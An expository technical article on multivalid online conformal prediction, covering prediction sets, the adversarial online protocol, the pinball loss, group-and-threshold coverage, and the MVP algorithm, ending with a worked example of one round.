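# Multivalid online conformal prediction against adversarial data sequences

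## Prediction sets and coverage when data arrive one at a time

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that quantify the uncertainty in a predictive model's output. A conformal method uses the model to produce a prediction set, which is a list of possible labels or an interval of possible values, rather than a single answer. The method sizes the set so that it contains the true answer at a frequency the user chooses, such as 90%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the earliest versions to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their collaborators in 1998 and 1999.

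The classical guarantee depends on the data arriving, roughly speaking, in random order. Online conformal prediction drops that assumption. Examples arrive one at a time, from any source and in any order, and the method adjusts the size of its sets as it goes. Multivalid online conformal prediction, as formulated in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), has a stricter goal. The chosen coverage frequency must hold within every group of examples that the user names in advance, and at every level of the threshold that determines set size, even when an adversary picks the data.

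### Scores, thresholds and nested sets

A conformal method uses a nonconformity score, a number $s(x,y)$ that measures how badly a candidate label $y$ fits the model's prediction $f(x)$ for an example with features $x$. In regression, the usual score is the absolute residual $s(x,y)=|f(x)-y|$. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand as 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the method accepts every value whose score is at most 0.08, the prediction set is the interval from 0.54 to 0.70. In general, a cut-off of $q$ gives an interval of width $2q$ centered on the forecast, minus any part outside the scale.

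For classification, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, score a label as one minus the probability that the model assigns to it. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph 0.70 for fox squirrel, 0.20 for grey squirrel and 0.06 for marmot. The scores are then 0.30, 0.80 and 0.94. A cut-off of 0.85 produces a set containing both squirrels, 0.95 adds the marmot, and 0.25 leaves the set empty.

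The cut-off is the threshold, $q$, and the prediction set is

$$C_q(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le q\}.$$

Raising $q$ can add labels but never remove one, so the sets are nested. Ten labels allow 1,024 different sets, and each further label doubles that number. As Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth point out in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025), the score reduces the choice among these sets to the choice of one number. The true label is in the set exactly when its score is at most $q$, so checking whether the set contains it only requires comparing two numbers.

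Scores between 0 and 1 are convenient to work with. If scores run from $L$ to $U$, subtracting $L$ and dividing by $U-L$ rescales them to this range. Multiplying a threshold by $U-L$ and adding $L$ converts it back to the original units. On the 0-to-1 scale, the threshold $q=1$ always admits every label.

Nothing so far requires a good score, but with a bad one the sets have to be large to reach the chosen frequency. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case, in which the scores are pure noise and the sets are random samples of the possible labels, just large enough to contain the true label at that frequency. A less extreme fault is that, at a given threshold, the absolute residual produces intervals of the same width for every example, although some labels may be much noisier than others. Dividing the residual by an estimate of the local noise lets the width vary. The methods in the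 rest of the subject take the score as given and adjust only the threshold.

### Split conformal prediction and the place of exchangeability

With a fixed dataset the most common way to set the threshold is split conformal prediction. One part of the data trains the model. The other part, $n$ calibration examples that played no role in training, supplies $n$ scores. The method sorts these scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as its threshold, with

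$$k=\lceil (1-\delta)(n+1)\rceil,$$

where $1-\delta$ is the target coverage and the brackets mean rounding up. For 500 calibration examples and a target of 90%, $k$ is 451. With eight examples or fewer, $k$ comes out larger than $n$, and the method has to return every label.

Data are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from an urn, which are not independent. The argument for split conformal prediction uses exchangeability only once, to show that the new example's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among itself and the $n$ calibration scores, provided no two scores are equal. The new score is at or below the $k$-th smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores, which has probability $k/(n+1)$.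 With 500 calibration examples this is 451/501, just over 90%. In general the probability lies between $1-\delta$ and $1-\delta+1/(n+1)$ for any model and distribution. Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

Without exchangeability, the rank of a new score need not be uniform, and the coverage guarantee no longer holds. If scores rise steadily, each new score exceeds every earlier one, so a threshold taken from past scores misses every time. Real data can cause milder failures of the same kind. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), which introduced the online method ACI, forecasts stock price volatility with a 90% coverage target and takes the threshold from the scores of the latest 1,250 trading days. Even with that rolling update, the method with a fixed target level failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage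 company, during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès chose to show this stock and three others, out of twelve, because the failure was clear there, so the example doesn't show how often such failures happen.

### The online protocol and the adversary

The online setting replaces the assumption about the data with a game between a learner, meaning the prediction algorithm, and an adversary, meaning whatever produces the data. The game lasts $T$ rounds. In round $t$, as Bastani and colleagues set it out:

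1. The learner fixes a score function $s_t$, which may come from a model trained on all earlier examples. The adversary may observe it.
2. The adversary chooses a joint distribution over features and label. The learner receives the features $x_t$ but learns nothing about the label.
3. The learner picks a threshold $q_t$ and outputs the set of labels whose score is at most $q_t$.
4. The learner receives the true label $y_t$.

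This scheme uses no separate calibration set. The score function may change each round and depend on past data in any way, so the learner can train the model on every past example.

The adversary need not be malicious. It represents the worst case, so a guarantee against it also covers, for example, a market that changes after a new law. The setting is demanding because an adaptive adversary can see the full transcript before each round, including every past feature vector, score and threshold. The guarantee must hold against all such adversaries, including one designed with knowledge of the learner's algorithm.

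The adversary moves before the learner sets the current round's threshold $q_t$, so $q_t$ is the only thing it cannot observe when it moves. If the learner never randomises, the adversary could still compute $q_t$ in advance and place the score just above it in every round where $q_t$ is below 1. If the learner draws $q_t$ at random, the adversary cannot predict the value drawn, though it may know the distribution.

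*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) assumes a weaker, oblivious adversary, which may pick the worst sequence it can find but must commit to the whole sequence before the first round, so it cannot react to the thresholds. A guarantee against an adaptive adversary also holds against an oblivious one, but the reverse is not true.

The protocol has a shorter form. The label affects coverage only through its score, and the adversary may know the score function before it chooses how to generate the label. Any distribution over labels therefore amounts to a distribution over scores. Bastani and colleagues drop the label and let the adversary choose the score directly:

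1. The adversary chooses a joint distribution over the features $x_t$ and a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1, and the learner receives $x_t$.
2. The learner picks $q_t$.
3. The learner receives $s_t$.

From here on, $s_t$ is the score of the true label in round $t$. The short form may give the adversary slightly more freedom than it has in practice. It lets the adversary choose any score between 0 and 1, whereas a classifier with three classes has at most three possible scores in each round. The theory still applies, since a guarantee that holds against the freer adversary also holds against the restricted one.

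### Why the aim is to hit the target

Split conformal prediction comes with a probability that the next set contains the truth. In the online game there may be no fixed distribution behind the data, and the data may not even be random. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that without assumptions on the distribution the best one can generally hope for is a statement about the long run. The quantity to control is the empirical coverage, the share of rounds in which the set contained the true label:

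$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[s_t\le q_t],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all rounds like this, it is the marginal coverage.

Coverage can be too high. A learner that plays $q_t=1$ in every round has perfect coverage, but its sets are uninformative because each one contains every label. A learner that covers 98% of the labels when the user asked for 90% is probably issuing larger sets than necessary, and it misinforms anyone who reads them as 90% sets.

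When data are exchangeable and there are no ties, the coverage probability of split conformal prediction exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$. This bound does not automatically hold for an adversarial stream. Bastani and colleagues therefore count a deviation in either direction as an error and aim to bring $\left|\text{coverage}-(1-\delta)\right|$ close to zero. Average coverage can still meet this aim when overcoverage on easy examples offsets undercoverage on hard ones, so multivalid methods apply the same two-sided test to each group and to each range of thresholds, called a bucket.

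### The pinball loss

Choosing a threshold that covers 90% of the scores means finding their 90% quantile, the smallest value with at least 90% of the scores at or below it. There is a loss function whose minimum sits at that point. The pinball loss for threshold $q$ and score $s$ is

$$\ell(q,s)=\begin{cases}(1-\delta)\,(s-q) & \text{if } s>q,\\[2pt] \delta\,(q-s) & \text{if } s\le q.\end{cases}$$

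The pinball loss is an absolute error with unequal weights. For a target of 90%, the loss is 0.9 per unit of distance when the threshold is below the score and 0.1 per unit when it is above. For a target of 50%, the weights are equal, so the loss is half the ordinary absolute error and the median minimises it.

We can check the 90% claim on a small example with eleven scores: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The table shows the total loss over these scores for several thresholds.

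| Threshold $q$ | Loss from scores below $q$ | Loss from scores above $q$ | Total | Scores covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 11 of 11 (100%) |

The total is smallest at 0.9, which is also the 90% quantile because it is the smallest threshold that covers at least 90% of the scores. Raising the threshold slightly adds 0.1 per unit for each score already covered and saves 0.9 per unit for each score still above it. Between 0.8 and 0.9, nine scores are covered and two are not, so the total changes at a rate of $9\times 0.1-2\times 0.9=-0.9$ and falls. Between 0.9 and 1, the rate is $10\times 0.1-1\times 0.9=+0.1$, so the total rises.

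The same calculation for a single round gives the fact on which much of the later theory depends. The slope of the loss in $q$ is $\delta$ if the threshold lies above the score and $-(1-\delta)$ if it lies below. One expression captures both cases:

$$g_t=\mathbf{1}[s_t\le q_t]-(1-\delta).$$

This is the round's coverage (1 or 0) minus the target. When the threshold equals the score, the loss has a kink, and any slope between $-(1-\delta)$ and $\delta$ is a valid subgradient. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) uses $\delta$, because a label whose score equals the threshold belongs to the prediction set. With this choice, the formula holds in every round.

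Averaging over the rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[s_t\le q_t]-(1-\delta),$$

so the average gradient is the coverage error, sign included. If eight of ten sets contain the truth and the target is 90%, the gradients add up to $8\times 0.1-2\times 0.9=-1$. Their average is $-0.1$, and coverage is indeed ten percentage points too low.

The identity is arithmetic and requires no assumption about where the scores came from, so it holds against an adaptive adversary as well as on exchangeable data. An algorithm can therefore control coverage by keeping the running sum of the gradients small. If the sum stays between $-5$ and $5$, for example, coverage is within half a percentage point of the target after 1,000 rounds. A natural way to try to keep the sum small is to move the threshold against the gradient after each round, up by a large step after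 a miss and down by a step one ninth as large after a hit. Ramalingam and colleagues describe ACI as gradient descent of this kind on the pinball loss.

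## What multivalid coverage requires

A small running sum of gradients guarantees marginal coverage, but sets that achieve marginal coverage can still be useless or unfair. With a 90% target and 1,000 rounds, a learner that outputs every possible label in 900 rounds and the empty set in the other 100 meets the target exactly, whatever the adversary does, but its sets give no information about any example. Bastani and colleagues call this strategy "cheating", and in one of their experiments ACI drifted towards it when the scores arrived in rising order.

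Now suppose the sets are informative, but 900 of the rounds concern a majority group and 100 a minority. If the sets contain the true label in every majority round and in no minority round, coverage is again exactly 90%. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Online Multivalid Learning*, similarly note that medical prognoses with a 95% guarantee can miss every member of a demographic group that makes up less than 5% of the population. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, measured a smaller gap of the same kind when predicting how heavily 15,656 people in an American survey used medical services. With a 90% target, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people.

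Checking coverage within each group reveals the neglected minority but not the cheating strategy. A learner that tosses a biased coin in each round, outputting all labels with probability 0.9 and none otherwise, covers about 90% of every group. It even covers each individual with probability 0.9, as *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) notes before dismissing the method as meaningless. Checking coverage at each threshold detects this strategy, because the full sets always contain the true label and the empty ones never do. But this check can miss the neglected minority if the learner uses the same thresholds for both groups. Multivalid coverage therefore conditions on the group and the threshold together.

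### The definition

The user names a family $\mathcal{G}$ of groups. Each group $G$ is a subset of the feature space, and groups may overlap in any way. The user also picks a number $m$ and divides the range of thresholds into $m$ equal buckets:

$$B(i)=\left[\tfrac{i-1}{m},\tfrac{i}{m}\right)\ \text{for } i<m,\qquad B(m)=\left[\tfrac{m-1}{m},1\right].$$

After $T$ rounds, the group-bucket pair $(G,i)$ consists of the rounds in which the example belonged to $G$ and the threshold fell in $B(i)$. Write $n_{G,i}$ for the number of these rounds and $H_{G,i}$ for the coverage on them:

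$$H_{G,i}=\frac{1}{n_{G,i}}\sum_{t\le T:\;x_t\in G,\;q_t\in B(i)}\mathbf{1}[s_t\le q_t].$$

The thresholds are $(\alpha,m)$-multivalid, in the definition of Bastani and colleagues, if

$$\left|H_{G,i}-(1-\delta)\right|\le\alpha(n_{G,i})$$

for every group $G$ in $\mathcal{G}$ and every bucket $i$. A pair with no rounds imposes no condition.

In the electricity forecast, the threshold was 0.08. With $m=20$, this falls in the second bucket, which runs from 0.05 to 0.10. If the named groups are weekdays, winter days and days below freezing, a freezing Tuesday in January counts towards three pairs, one for each group. Coverage has to be near 90% for every pair of group and bucket, such as the winter days with a threshold in the second bucket.

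The allowance $\alpha$ depends on the number of rounds because coverage is noisy over short sequences. Even if each of a learner's sets had exactly a 90% chance of containing the truth, its coverage would fluctuate. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/100}$, or three percentage points, over 100 independent rounds and 0.3 points over 10,000. Bastani and colleagues use an allowance that shrinks at nearly this rate, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to a constant from their proof.

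The earlier definition of Gupta and colleagues used a single number $\alpha$ and an allowance of $\alpha T/n$, which is much looser for small pairs. With $T=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.05$, a pair of 500 rounds has an allowance of 1, so any coverage is acceptable. A learner could exploit this by spreading its thresholds randomly over 20 buckets, leaving about 500 rounds or fewer in each pair. Gupta and colleagues warn of this trivial solution and advise setting $\alpha$ far below $1/m$.

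### Groups, thresholds and both together

Two weaker conditions follow from the same idea. Group-conditional coverage is coverage near $1-\delta$ over all the rounds of each group, whatever the thresholds were. Threshold-calibrated coverage is coverage near $1-\delta$ over all the rounds of each bucket, whatever groups the examples belonged to. Neither implies the other. Take two groups that don't overlap, two buckets, and 100 rounds in each of the four pairs. In the first example coverage is right for each group and wrong for each bucket:

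| | Low thresholds | High thresholds | All rounds of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Group B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| All rounds of the bucket | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Rearranging the same four numbers makes it right for each bucket and wrong for each group:

| | Low thresholds | High thresholds | All rounds of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Group B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
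| All rounds of the bucket | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A third arrangement satisfies both conditions perfectly and is still not multivalid:

| | Low thresholds | High thresholds | All rounds of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Group B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| All rounds of the bucket | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For members of group B, prediction sets with a low threshold have a nominal coverage of 90% but contained the true outcome in only 80 of 100 rounds. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since 80 is more than three standard deviations below the expected 90.

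Multivalid coverage implies coverage on each group, because a group's coverage is the average of the coverage on its group-threshold pairs, weighted by the number of rounds in each. The group's coverage error is therefore at most the same weighted average of the errors allowed on its pairs. If the user includes the whole feature space as a group, multivalid coverage also implies threshold-calibrated and marginal coverage.

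When groups overlap, correct coverage on each group may not give correct overall coverage unless the whole space is also included as a group. Suppose 100 examples belong only to A, 100 only to B, and 100 to both, with coverage of 80%, 80% and 100% respectively. Then A and B each have 90% coverage (180 of 200), but overall coverage is 87% (260 of 300). Coverage on the intersection is 100%, so the 90% rate on A and B doesn't carry over to it either. A user who cares about coverage for older women therefore needs to include older women as a group, in addition to women and older people.

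### Scores that make the target unreachable

For some score distributions, no threshold gives 90% coverage, even if the learner knows the distribution. A regression model that is always exactly right has a residual of 0 in every round, so every threshold from 0 to 1 gives 100% coverage. If the score is always 0.4, thresholds of 0.4 or more always cover it and smaller ones never do. The learner could mix thresholds from both sides of 0.4 to reach 90% on average, but that is the cheating strategy again. With ten buckets, 0.4 is a boundary, so the bucket above it would have 100% coverage and the bucket below it 0%.

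If the score had always been 0.35, the learner could have satisfied the definition by mixing 0.34 and 0.36, which are in the same bucket. But this strategy depends on where the bucket boundaries lie and on the learner knowing the score almost exactly in advance.

Bastani and colleagues rule out such cases with an assumption they take from Gupta and colleagues. They split each bucket into $r$ equal steps, which gives a grid of possible thresholds $0,\tfrac{1}{rm},\tfrac{2}{rm},\dots,1$. A score distribution is $(\rho,rm)$-smooth if

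$$\Pr[a\le s\le b]\le\rho\quad\text{whenever } 0\le a\le b\le 1 \text{ and } b-a\le\tfrac{1}{rm}.$$

Any interval no longer than one grid step must have probability at most $\rho$ in every round and for every feature vector $x$.

If the score distribution is smooth, some threshold on the grid has a coverage probability within $\rho$ of the target $1-\delta$. This is because the coverage probability is at most $\rho$ at a threshold of 0, rises by at most $\rho$ with each grid step, and reaches 1 at a threshold of 1. For scores spread uniformly over the range, with $m=10$ and $r=100$, the step length and $\rho$ are both 0.001. A discrete distribution can also be smooth if it has enough values, but $\rho$ cannot be smaller than the probability of its most likely value, however fine the grid.

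The assumption limits the adversary more than it may seem to, because it applies to the distribution the adversary picks in each round, not to the spread of scores over many rounds. An adversary who chooses each score exactly plays a point mass every round, which violates the assumption even if the scores are perfectly spread out over the whole game. Any fixed historical dataset violates it for the same reason.

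The learner can remove the limit by adding noise. Suppose it adds to each score a random number drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Whatever the adversary did, the noisy score has a probability density of at most $1/(2\varepsilon)$, so an interval of length $1/(rm)$ has probability at most

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon rm}.$$

Gupta and colleagues do this calculation for noise added to labels and set $r=1/(2\rho m\varepsilon)$ to reduce the bound to any chosen $\rho$. For $m=20$, noise of at most 0.001 and $\rho=0.01$, this gives $r=2{,}500$. The finer grid slows their algorithm, but it does not increase the running time or error bound of the algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, who therefore treat smoothness as a mild assumption.

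With noise added, the two-sided guarantee applies to the noisy scores, but the user cares about the original ones. Raising each threshold by $\varepsilon$ ensures that a set which covers the noisy score also covers the original, so coverage of the original scores can't be lower than coverage of the noisy ones, but it can be higher. For example, if the original score is always 0.4 and the noise is at most 0.001, the 90% quantile of the noisy score is 0.4008. With that threshold, the learner covers the noisy score 90% of the time and the original every time. No single threshold can cover a constant score exactly 90% of the time, however much noise is used.

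### What multivalid coverage leaves open

A patient would like a guarantee that holds for patients exactly like her. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a patient with high blood pressure, for whom a model predicts with 95% confidence that a drug will bring her reading to between 70 and 80. If the 95% is an average over all patients, the drug may still tend to raise the blood pressure of people who share her characteristics. Multivalid coverage is also an average, but it is taken only over the named groups she belongs to and the rounds with similar thresholds.

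Coverage for each $x$ is impossible without assumptions on the data. Barber and colleagues restate a result of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman: if a method guarantees such coverage for every distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every $x$ that has probability zero. A continuous feature such as exact body weight practically never takes the same value twice, so the data cannot rule out a sudden change in the labels at any particular value. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still starts from this result.

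Barber and colleagues also studied an intermediate goal, coverage of at least 95% on every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population, without naming the subgroups in advance. A crude way to achieve this is to issue 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones. If a method misses at most 0.5% of all labels, it misses at most 5% of the labels in any such subgroup, even if all the misses fall there, because 0.5% is one-twentieth of 10%. They proved that, when the features are continuous, no method can do essentially better on interval length. They found the same barrier for named families that are too rich for the amount of data, such as all half-spaces when the number of features is more than twice the number of examples. These limits are a reason, beyond convenience, to choose a finite family of groups beforehand.

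Multivalid coverage also guarantees little for group-bucket pairs with few rounds. Five rounds can only produce coverage of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so the error is at least ten points whatever the learner does. Such pairs are common. With 40 groups and 20 buckets, there are 800 pairs. If 10,000 examples arrive and each belongs to four groups, a pair has 50 rounds on average, and chance alone gives its coverage a standard deviation of more than four points. The learner's thresholds will usually cluster in some buckets and leave others nearly empty.

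The definition doesn't constrain the size of the sets. Threshold calibration rules out the mixture of full and empty sets, but it is easy to satisfy when the data are independent draws from one distribution. A learner that always used the overall 90% quantile of the scores as its threshold would use a single bucket and have the right coverage there, even if the scores were pure noise. The only further requirement would be correct coverage within each group.

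### Disjoint groups and overlapping groups

When groups don't overlap and the data are exchangeable, a simpler method is to run split conformal prediction separately in each group, as Romano and colleagues do, using only that group's calibration examples to set its threshold. The usual split conformal guarantee then holds within each group, with the group's number of calibration examples in place of $n$. All members of a group get the same threshold, so each group occupies a single bucket, and the result is multivalid up to sampling error.

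In the medical survey, this brought coverage to 90.4% for non-white people and 90.2% for white people, using one model for both. On average, the intervals were about 8% wider than the ordinary method's for white people and about 6% narrower for non-white people. The ordinary method achieved nearly the same coverage with a better score, based on quantile regression, which lets the width of an interval vary from person to person. It then covered 90.5% of non-white people and 89.4% of white people.

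This method gives a person who belongs to several groups several thresholds, with no rule for choosing among them. One remedy is to calibrate separately on each combination of memberships, since correct coverage on every combination implies correct coverage on the groups they make up. But ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, and with a 90% coverage target, each combination needs at least nine calibration examples before its prediction sets can exclude any label.

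Barber and colleagues instead keep one threshold $q_G$ per group and give each example the largest threshold among its groups:

$$q(x)=\max_{G\in\mathcal{G}:\;x\in G}q_G.$$

The method computes a threshold $q_G$ for each group $G$ with enough calibration examples, using a slightly raised coverage target. Every member of $G$ then receives a threshold of at least $q_G$, so coverage in each of these groups is at least the original target.

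The excess can be considerable. Suppose the named groups are the whole population and B, a half of the population with noisier labels. The threshold that covers 90% of the population might be 0.2, which covers 82% of B and 98% of the others. Covering 90% of B takes a threshold of 0.3. The method uses 0.3 for members of B and 0.2 for everyone else, so coverage is 90% in B, 98% among the others, and 94% overall. More data would make the estimates of the two thresholds more precise but wouldn't remove the four extra points. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) say in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that the method systematically over-covers. Someone who only needs at least 90% coverage may accept that. Under multivalid coverage, it is an error, which can be corrected here by lowering the threshold for people outside B until 90% of them are covered too.

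### Origins in multicalibration

The definition adapts an idea about predicting averages. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. Her forecasts could still be too high in every valley and too low on every hill. To protect against this kind of discrimination, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a specified collection. They showed that this is feasible for any collection of large groups.

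Multicalibration of a mean prediction $\mu(x)$, and its counterpart for a threshold $q(x)$, can be written side by side, leaving out the error allowances:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid \mu(x)=p,\;x\in G]=p,\qquad \Pr[s\le q(x)\mid q(x)=q,\;x\in G]=1-\delta.$$

Jung, Noarov and colleagues call the second condition quantile multicalibration. Only this condition requires smoothness, because some score distributions have no threshold with exactly 90% coverage, whereas every label distribution on the 0-to-1 scale has a mean to predict.

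Bastani and colleagues credit the multivalid definition, in the special case of prediction intervals, to Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), who extended multicalibration from means to variances and higher moments. The variance of a population is not generally the average of the variances of its parts. If half the examples always have the label 0 and half always have 1, each half has variance 0 and the whole has variance 1/4. Jung, Lee and colleagues therefore conditioned on the predicted mean as well as the predicted variance. They used Chebyshev's inequality to turn the two predictions into an interval that was valid across the members of a group who had received the same predictions.

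These intervals had at least the target coverage and often far more. Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution, and for 90% coverage it gives an interval of 3.16 standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the labels follow a normal distribution, 1.64 standard deviations are enough, and the wider interval covers 99.8% of the labels.

Gupta and colleagues made the condition two-sided, moved it to the adversarial setting, and presented the resulting notion for intervals as new. Their learner chose both endpoints of each interval. With 20 buckets for each endpoint, there are 210 possible combinations, and choosing the right one required solving a large linear program in every round. Bastani and colleagues replaced the two endpoints with a threshold on a nonconformity score, so the learner chose only one number and the definition extended to labels of any type.

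## How the multivalid predictor chooses a threshold

Bastani and colleagues call their algorithm MVP, short for MultiValid Predictor. It keeps a coverage record for every group-bucket pair. When an example arrives, MVP checks the records for the groups that contain it and looks for two neighbouring buckets, one where coverage has been too high and one where it has been too low. It places the threshold at the boundary between them, using a weighted coin toss to choose the side.

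Before the first round, the user fixes the target $1-\delta$, the groups, the number of buckets $m$, the number $r$ of grid steps in each bucket, and a learning rate $\eta$, which controls how strongly large coverage errors outweigh small ones. The value of $\eta$ comes from the proof.

### The record for each group-bucket pair

MVP needs two numbers per pair. One is the count $n_{G,i}$ of earlier rounds in which the example belonged to $G$ and the threshold fell in bucket $i$. The other is the signed coverage error on those rounds:

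$$V_{G,i}=\sum_{\tau<t:\;x_\tau\in G,\;q_\tau\in B(i)}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_\tau\le q_\tau]-(1-\delta)\Big).$$

With a 90% target, every hit adds 0.1 to $V$ and every miss subtracts 0.9. A pair with 34 hits in 40 rounds has $V=34\times0.1-6\times0.9=-2$, so it is two hits short of the 36 needed for 90% coverage. A positive $V$ means overcoverage and a negative $V$ means undercoverage.

Each term of the sum is that round's pinball gradient $g_\tau$. A small running sum of these gradients was enough to control marginal coverage. MVP maintains a separate sum for each group-bucket pair, with the aim of keeping them all small at once. Each round changes the records of every group that contains the example, but only for the bucket that contains the threshold.

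### Combining the groups into a score for each bucket

An example usually belongs to several groups, and their records can disagree. In some bucket the method may have overcovered older people and undercovered women, and an older woman has just arrived. MVP settles this by combining the records into one number per bucket. The simpler of two versions that Bastani and colleagues describe is

$$C_i(x_t)=\sum_{G\in\mathcal{G}:\;x_t\in G}\Big(e^{\eta V_{G,i}}-e^{-\eta V_{G,i}}\Big).$$

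This is the bucket score, which is unrelated to the nonconformity score $s$. Each term has the same sign as $V_{G,i}$ and is zero when $V_{G,i}$ is zero. When $\eta V$ is small, the term is close to $2\eta V$, so the bucket score is roughly proportional to the sum of the errors. When $\eta V$ is large, the term grows exponentially in magnitude, so the largest error dominates the score.

Suppose $\eta=0.1$ and an example belongs to four groups, one with $V=30$ and three with $V=-10$. The bucket score is $20.0-3\times2.35=13.0$, so MVP treats the bucket as overcovering. A method based on the plain sum, which is zero, would treat it as balanced. Multivalid coverage limits the error on every pair separately, so several smaller errors must not cancel a large error of the opposite sign in another group.

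In the main version of MVP, each error is first divided by a quantity that grows with the number of rounds in the pair:

$$C_i(x_t)=\sum_{G\in\mathcal{G}:\;x_t\in G}\frac{1}{f(n_{G,i})}\left(e^{\eta V_{G,i}/f(n_{G,i})}-e^{-\eta V_{G,i}/f(n_{G,i})}\right),$$

$$f(n)=\sqrt{(n+1)\,\log^{1+\kappa}(n+2)},$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive constant. The function $f$ grows slightly faster than $\sqrt n$, and $f(n)/n$ is the allowance $\alpha(n)$ in the definition of multivalid coverage, up to a constant factor. The ratio $V/f(n)$ therefore measures the error as a multiple of what the definition tolerates. With $\kappa=0.1$, $f(100)$ is about 23 and $f(10{,}000)$ about 339. Coverage of 67% over 100 rounds and coverage of 86.6% over 10,000 rounds then give the same ratio, $-1$.

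For small errors, the un-normalised score adds up surplus and missing hits, while the normalised score approximately adds up errors in the coverage rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. Pairs with many rounds therefore weigh more in the un-normalised score, and a small group with poor coverage has more influence on the normalised one. Bastani and colleagues implemented both and found that they perform similarly, although the normalised score has the better guarantee for pairs with few rounds.

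### The three cases

With one score per bucket in hand, MVP follows a short rule:

- If $C_i>0$ for every bucket, it plays $q_t=0$.
- If $C_i<0$ for every bucket, it plays $q_t=1$.
- Otherwise it finds neighbouring buckets $i^*$ and $i^*+1$ whose scores have opposite signs, or of which at least one is zero. It then plays

$$q_t=\begin{cases}\dfrac{i^*}{m}-\dfrac{1}{rm} & \text{with probability } p_t,\\[8pt] \dfrac{i^*}{m} & \text{with probability } 1-p_t,\end{cases}\qquad p_t=\frac{|C_{i^*+1}|}{|C_{i^*}|+|C_{i^*+1}|}.$$

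When every bucket has overcovered, MVP chooses a threshold of 0. This covers only labels with a score of exactly 0, which smoothness makes rare, so the round almost certainly produces a miss and lowers the error in bucket 1. When every bucket has undercovered, MVP chooses a threshold of 1, which covers every label and adds a certain hit to bucket $m$. The cheating strategy also uses these almost empty and full sets, but MVP uses them only to correct an error that has the same sign in every bucket.

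In the remaining case, a suitable pair of neighbours always exists. If some bucket has a score of zero, it can be paired with either neighbour. If no score is zero, both signs occur, so the sign must change between some two neighbouring buckets. If there are several such pairs, the algorithm can use any of them, and the guarantee still holds.

The two candidate thresholds are one grid step apart but lie in different buckets. Buckets are closed on the left and open on the right, so $i^*/m$ is the first point of bucket $i^*+1$, and the grid point just below it is the last point of bucket $i^*$. At the start, all scores are zero and the formula for $p_t$ gives $0/0$. Bastani and colleagues set this to 0 in the published version and to 1 in an earlier version. The choice does not matter because neither bucket has an error to correct.

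### One round worked through

This illustration uses four buckets, $r=100$, a 90% target and $\eta=0.1$. Group A contains everyone, and group B is a subgroup. The first 120 rounds have produced the records below, and the next example belongs to both groups. The last column uses the un-normalised score.

| Bucket | Thresholds | Hits in A | $V$ for A | Hits in B | $V$ for B | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
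| 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 17 of 20 | −1 | 9 of 10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 34 of 40 | −2 | 17 of 20 | −1 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 37 of 40 | 1 | 19 of 20 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.75 to 1 | 19 of 20 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.20 |

For bucket 2, group A contributes $e^{-0.2}-e^{0.2}=-0.4027$ and group B contributes $e^{-0.1}-e^{0.1}=-0.2003$, which makes $-0.6030$. For bucket 3 each group contributes $0.2003$, which makes $0.4007$. The sign changes between these two buckets, so $i^*=2$ and the boundary is $2/4=0.5$. One grid step is $1/400=0.0025$. The probability of the lower threshold is

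$$p_t=\frac{0.4007}{0.6030+0.4007}=0.399.$$

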